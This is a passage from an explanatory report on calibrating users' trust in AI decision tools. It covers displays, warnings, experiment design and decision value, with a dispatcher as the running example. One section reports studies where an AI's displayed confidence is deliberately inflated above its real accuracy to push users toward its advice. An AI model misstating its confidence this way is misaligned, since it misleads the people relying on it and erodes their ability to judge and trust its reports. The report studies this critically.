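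Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is the only one of these studies to find that showing information over time improved users' estimates of accuracy, so it is the most encouraging evidence for streak-aware displays.

This study differs from the dispatcher's problem because the pilots saw a history of the system's confidence, not of its successes and failures, so the display didn't put a run of errors in context. The display also combined the current confidence level with the trend, and the current level alone might have produced the benefit. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had 15 experts.

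*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of showing an expected range. The researchers gave 51 delivery and ride-service drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw only an average, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, set at the 10th and 90th percentiles of earnings. The researchers expected the ranges to lower trust by making error more visible, but the ranges raised it.

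This result makes it seem less likely that users will reject a tool just because it displays uncertainty. It doesn't show that ranges correct beliefs about accuracy, since the researchers used the drivers' view of the tool's accuracy to explain trust. The ranges also described earnings, whereas the dispatcher's display would describe how many predictions should be right.

For alerts, the closest work is on cues that appear only when a user seems to trust a system too much or too little. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada note that many studies have examined continuous information about a system, but few have examined how to detect misplaced trust. The NDIA presentation reports that, in a 2020 experiment by the same researchers, every kind of cue improved trust calibration compared with no cue. The presentation recommends showing cues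 only when trust needs correcting.

That advice supports brief alerts over a permanent display. However, Okamura and Yamada's method responds to problems in the user's behaviour, while a change alert responds to problems in the tool's results. A dispatcher who already double-checks everything might get no cue from their method but a false alarm from a change alert.

### Warnings about past performance

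A simpler option would be a line of text such as "A short run of errors may be due to chance." The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long required a similar warning in mutual fund advertisements that quote past returns, saying that those returns don't guarantee future ones. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments and concludes that the current warning doesn't work, because investors believe that past trends will continue. Investors understood the warning, so clearer language alone is unlikely to be enough.

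More specific warnings may do better. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested disclaimers in fund advertisements. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), students responded more to a warning that funds that beat their rivals in the past generally don't keep doing so, though it did not fully dissuade them. The researchers conceded that the students had probably read the advertisements more carefully than ordinary readers would. The study by Johnson and colleagues similarly recommended that the warning call past performance irrelevant, according to *Quoted*, a news item from the USC Marshall business school.

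Mandatory disclaimers in general have a worse record. *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experiments. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18, and were useless or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

These results give reason to doubt that a general caution would help the dispatcher, but fund warnings and streak-aware displays have different aims. Past returns are weak evidence of future returns, so a perfect warning would make investors ignore them. Taha asked why regulators should permit the figures at all if that is the goal. A tool's record is evidence of its accuracy, so the dispatcher should give it the right weight instead of ignoring it. An expected range at least gives her a figure to compare with the run. Whether she would use it is unknown, because the fund experiments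 studied investment choices, not estimates of accuracy.

### The missing experiment

To test whether these displays work, researchers would need to assign people to them at random and compare what people believe about the system's accuracy with its actual accuracy. Every participant could start with the same truthful summary of 200 earlier cases. One group would then see only individual results, another would see a general warning about chance, and the remaining groups would each see one of the four displays. Everyone would need to see the confidence scores, so that the group with the error count had no extra information about individual predictions.

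The experiment has to include both a stable system and a declining one. Both could be right 80% of the time for the first 36 cases and then miss four in a row. The stable system's four misses would be due to chance, and its accuracy would stay at 80%, while the declining system's misses would be the start of a fall to 50%. Participants would then see 40 more cases, which is usually enough to detect a drop that large.

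An experiment that tests only a stable system could be badly misleading. Suppose that, after a streak of misses, people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy from 80% to 60% without a display, but only to 75% with a reassuring one. If the system is stable and its accuracy is still 80%, the display cuts the error in their estimate from 20 points to 5. If the system is declining and its accuracy has fallen to 50%, the display raises the error from 10 points to 25. The average error across the two systems is 15 points with or without the display.

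People may well need help noticing a decline in accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), a rise or fall in an image detector's accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. Among people who corrected the detector's errors, those who saw it improve agreed more that it was using their feedback properly than those who saw no change. Those who saw it decline did not differ significantly from either group.

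The main outcome should be perceived accuracy as a percentage, which *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* measured between rounds. Participants could estimate how many of the next 100 similar predictions will be right, once just before the four misses, once just after them, and again after 20 and 40 more cases. Nobody can reliably tell the two systems apart straight after the run, so a good display should keep people uncertain at that point and then help them reach the correct estimate, 80% or 50%, sooner.

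A display experiment could follow Herold and colleagues in keeping the outcomes identical, and change only the screen. It could also use their reversed records to test whether a display reduces the effect of order when the totals are the same.

A second version could withhold the individual results, so that participants learn about errors only from the display. Jones and colleagues think that much everyday use of AI may happen without feedback on whether answers are right, and a display might partly substitute for that feedback.

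If the alert score is at zero before the four misses, an alert set at 11 points will give a false alarm soon afterwards to only about a fifth of people using the stable system. To learn how people respond to repeated false alarms, the researchers would therefore have to deliberately select some records that contain several.

The experiment would also have to be large. If the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a 3-point improvement with 80% power takes about 250 people for each combination of display and system. Testing six displays with two systems would require about 3,000 people. With 18 people in each group, as in the study of meal choices, a display would have to improve estimates by about 11 points for the same power.

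## Whether accurate beliefs lead to better decisions

A display that brings users' estimates closer to a tool's accuracy may not change their decisions. Suppose the dispatcher, working alone, is right about 70% of deliveries, while the tool is right about 80%. If she knows nothing else that separates one delivery from another, she should follow the tool whenever its answer differs from hers. She will do that whether she believes it is right 80% or 90% of the time, so correcting her belief from 90% to 80% does not change her decisions. If she believes it is right only 65% of the time, she will use her own judgement and get 70% of deliveries right instead of 80%.

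### When a correction changes the choice

In this example, it matters only whether her belief is above or below 70%. Raising it from 65% to 72% gains her the full 10 points, even though she still underrates the tool by 8. A much larger correction, from 50% to 69%, gains her nothing.

A user also has to know how accurate she is herself. If she thinks she is right 85% of the time and believes the tool is right 90% of the time, she will follow the tool. If the tool's true accuracy is below 85% but above her actual accuracy, learning the true figure will lead her to overrule the tool and make worse decisions.

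Overestimating the tool's accuracy starts to matter when the dispatcher has a third option. Suppose a wrong prediction costs the firm $20, and she can phone the driver for $3 to find out for certain. The call is worth making if the tool has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If the tool is 80% accurate, skipping the call costs $4 on average, so she should phone. But if she believes it is 90% accurate, she expects to lose only $2, skips the call, and costs the firm an average of $1 more per delivery.

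Real users switch less sharply than this. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, believing the AI was more accurate made people only somewhat more likely to hand it a question.

### Why the overall figure can't show which advice to reject

Over 200 deliveries, the tool is right on 160 and the dispatcher on 140. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 76 deliveries, with the tool right on 48 and the dispatcher right on 28. Someone who always picked the right side would get 188 deliveries right. But knowing that the tool is 80% accurate overall doesn't help the dispatcher tell these disagreements apart, so the best she can do with that figure is follow the tool every time and get 160 right.

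To do better, she needs information that varies from case to case, such as the type of route. If she is right on 70% of both city and rural deliveries, she should follow the tool in the city, where it gets 135 right, and rely on her own judgment for the 50 rural deliveries, where she gets 35 right. Her total is then 170. Guo and colleagues use the term "rational baseline" for the result of always following either the person or the tool, whichever is better overall, which is 160 here. Their "rational benchmark" is the best result that the available information allows, which is 170 if the type of route is her only other clue. The difference, 5 percentage points, is the most she can gain by choosing case by case.

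This bears on a dispute about what counts as relying on a tool too much. Raees and Papangelis use a common definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, a dispatcher who always follows the tool relies on it too much in 28 cases, even if she could not have told from her screen that the tool was wrong. Guo and colleagues would compare her with someone who had the same information. Their test seems better, because the common definition can suggest a harmful remedy. If a trainer told her to be more sceptical and she rejected the tool's advice in a random half of the cases where she and the tool disagreed, she would get about 150 right.

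The student dropout experiment shows how hard it is for people with AI advice to be more accurate than the AI alone. In the group asked to decide before seeing the advice, first answers were right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the AI's. Spillner and colleagues conclude that participants had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. Participants may also have had useful knowledge but been unable to tell when to act on it, because they got no feedback on which answers were right.

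Users might learn when to overrule a tool by combining its confidence with their own. For predictions with two possible outcomes, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people can learn the best decision policy more efficiently if the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. Perfect alignment is a demanding condition, and the result is theoretical.

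### Assistance that adapts to trust

A designer can also try to improve decisions without correcting beliefs about accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that behaves differently when a user's trust is very low or very high. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answers were right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients.

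When doctors' first answers differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust therefore seems to affect how much advice doctors accept, whether or not the advice is correct, and lowering it would lead them to accept fewer misdiagnoses but reject more correct diagnoses. However, the researchers did not assign trust at random, and doctors who reported high trust may have been less sure of these particular diagnoses.

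A doctor can have an accurate belief about the AI and still reject its correct diagnoses. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 71% of the time. A doctor who knew only these two figures would have kept her own answer every time, rejecting every correct AI diagnosis that differed from hers.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, while Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25. Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the cases at each level of trust before calculating their correlations, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

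They then tested four interventions, each shown only when trust was below 5 or above 8. A supporting explanation gave reasons for the AI's answer, and a counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. The table compares results with those of a group that got no intervention, in cases of disagreement at the relevant level of trust. Each range covers results across the tasks and versions of the AI.

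| Intervention | Trust | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Rejection of correct advice down 13–31%, accuracy up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Acceptance of wrong advice down 10–23%, accuracy up 8–20% |
| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | Below 5 | Little or none |
| Forced 10-second pause before the final answer | Above 8 | Fewer inappropriate decisions, higher accuracy |

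Using both kinds of explanation, each at its own level of trust, gave the best results overall. Showing explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw them on every case saw too many misleading ones. This is plausible because they asked GPT-4o for a convincing case for each option, whether or not it judged the option correct, so a doctor with low trust could read a persuasive defence of a misdiagnosis.

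The results also held with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. When trust was low or high, accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them. Each group had 30 people.

In these comparisons, the low-trust moments in the two groups may involve different kinds of people, because an explanation on one problem can change a user's trust on the next. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may have helped by itself. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help, though. Spillner and colleagues found that requiring people to give their own answer before seeing the advice raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58%, the opposite of what an earlier study had found.

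The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction. The AI's accuracy over the last five problems had a correlation of only 0.35 with reported trust in new sessions, and their best method reached 0.51. A working system would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it would also need a better trigger than high trust, because high trust does little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

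### Showing more confidence than the tool has

Changing the confidence figure is a more direct way to influence decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reported that people made better decisions when the advice looked more certain than it was.

The researchers first studied how people used honest advice. Participants dated paintings, identified cities from photographs, looked for sarcasm in online comments, and guessed incomes from census data. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The researchers told people that it was right about 80% of the time. People answered 64% to 73% of questions correctly on their own, depending on the task, and 74% to 77% after seeing the advice. Although the 80% figure was roughly correct, they still did worse than they would have by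 always following the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to find a better display. If c is the tool's real confidence in its answer, the display shows d, where

log[d / (1 − d)] = α × log[c / (1 − c)] + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows each probability unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, it shows 60% as 80%, 80% as 92% and 95% as 98%, but the recommended answer never changes.

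New participants in the United States generally did better with the altered display. In a second sample, from the United Kingdom, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities with the altered display than with honest confidence. The improvement was significant in the combined data from both countries (p = 0.009).

The argument for altering displayed probabilities is that people don't weigh unaltered ones as they should. Nizri and colleagues based their altered probabilities on prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks. With the parameter value they used for American participants, a stated 90% affects decisions as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. A designer who wants a 79% forecast to carry its proper weight would therefore display 90%. Decisions did track the altered probabilities more closely, but that doesn't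 show that people decided better.

Whether overstatement helps depends on how much better the tool is than its user. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and people alone were right on 64%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the gain fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

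*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people gained less from an AI's advice when its stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. The 126 participants identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time and showed average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. Advice from the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People adopted the overconfident AI's advice more often, including when it was wrong. The two studies may be compatible, since people have less to gain from following an AI more often when it is right 70% of the time.

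Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy and gave them feedback during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence. Their trust in the AI's predictions was lower than in the first experiment, they rejected more good advice, and their results were no better. The same support did not significantly lower trust in the calibrated AI. A firm that inflates its tool's confidence therefore risks both losing the benefit and having users reject more good advice when they find out.

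Users may learn to correct for inflated confidence figures without being told about them. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI, so a dispatcher who gets feedback could come to read "92%" as 80%. She would then make the same decisions as she would have made with accurate figures. Without feedback, the inflated figures might keep their effect, but only because she never finds out that they are wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not give participants feedback on individual questions or study how people adapt over time. They acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say that the method is not suitable for practical use.

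Inflated figures would also make an ordinary number of errors look like a decline in accuracy. They could distort the dispatcher's beliefs about their own accuracy as well as the system's, and the dispatcher has to compare the two. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's, stayed there after the AI was gone, and for most of them became a worse guide to their own accuracy.

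The case against altering the display is stronger for any tool people use repeatedly. A designer could instead state the fact relevant to the decision, such as "When you and the tool disagree, the tool is right 63% of the time." The 63% comes from the dispatcher's record (48 of 76), so the message would not mislead users, though none of these experiments tested one like it.

### Problems without a checkable answer

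These examples all assume that someone can eventually determine which answer was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers also make this assumption about decisions where it doesn't hold. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is correct and the hiker follows its advice, but the path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its accuracy, but we learn very little from that about whether she decided well.

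Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where people can list the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, where they don't fully know the goals or what might happen. They argue that matching trust to performance suits small-world problems because it needs an answer someone can check, a standard that doesn't change, and a fixed list of options and aims. A large-world problem may lack all of these. The AI may even change what the user wants, which would also change the standard for judging its advice. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues has the same limitation, because it works only once the problem has been defined.

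Benk and Sokol also point out that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back, or call someone who knows the area. A tool that offers one answer to accept or reject doesn't help her think of these alternatives. They would like AI to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals, as well as pick an option.

Some of the experiments fit this description. In the dropout study, the predictions were meant to help a support office decide which students to assist. The study could score predictions of whether a student would drop out, but not decisions about whether to spend the office's limited resources on that student. The two differ because some students will leave whatever anyone does.

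Accurate beliefs remain useful wherever answers can be checked, even if they are not enough for a good decision. Large problems usually contain smaller questions that can be checked. The hiker needs to know which path is shorter, and if she wrongly believed that the tool was bad at distances, she might take the longer path into the storm. Her mistake was to treat distance as the only thing that mattered. A summary such as "Tested on path length, not on safety" would have given her an accurate belief about the tool and a hint of what else to consider.

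Benk and Sokol accept much of this. They say that trust calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, and they object to its use as a general-purpose approach. They propose judging a decision by how people reached it, which is harder to test, and they concede that many would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. But they could fairly answer that a precise accuracy figure draws attention to whatever the firm happened to measure. A doctor may know exactly how often an AI's diagnoses are right and still have to ask whether her patient would accept a risky operation for the chance of a few more years.
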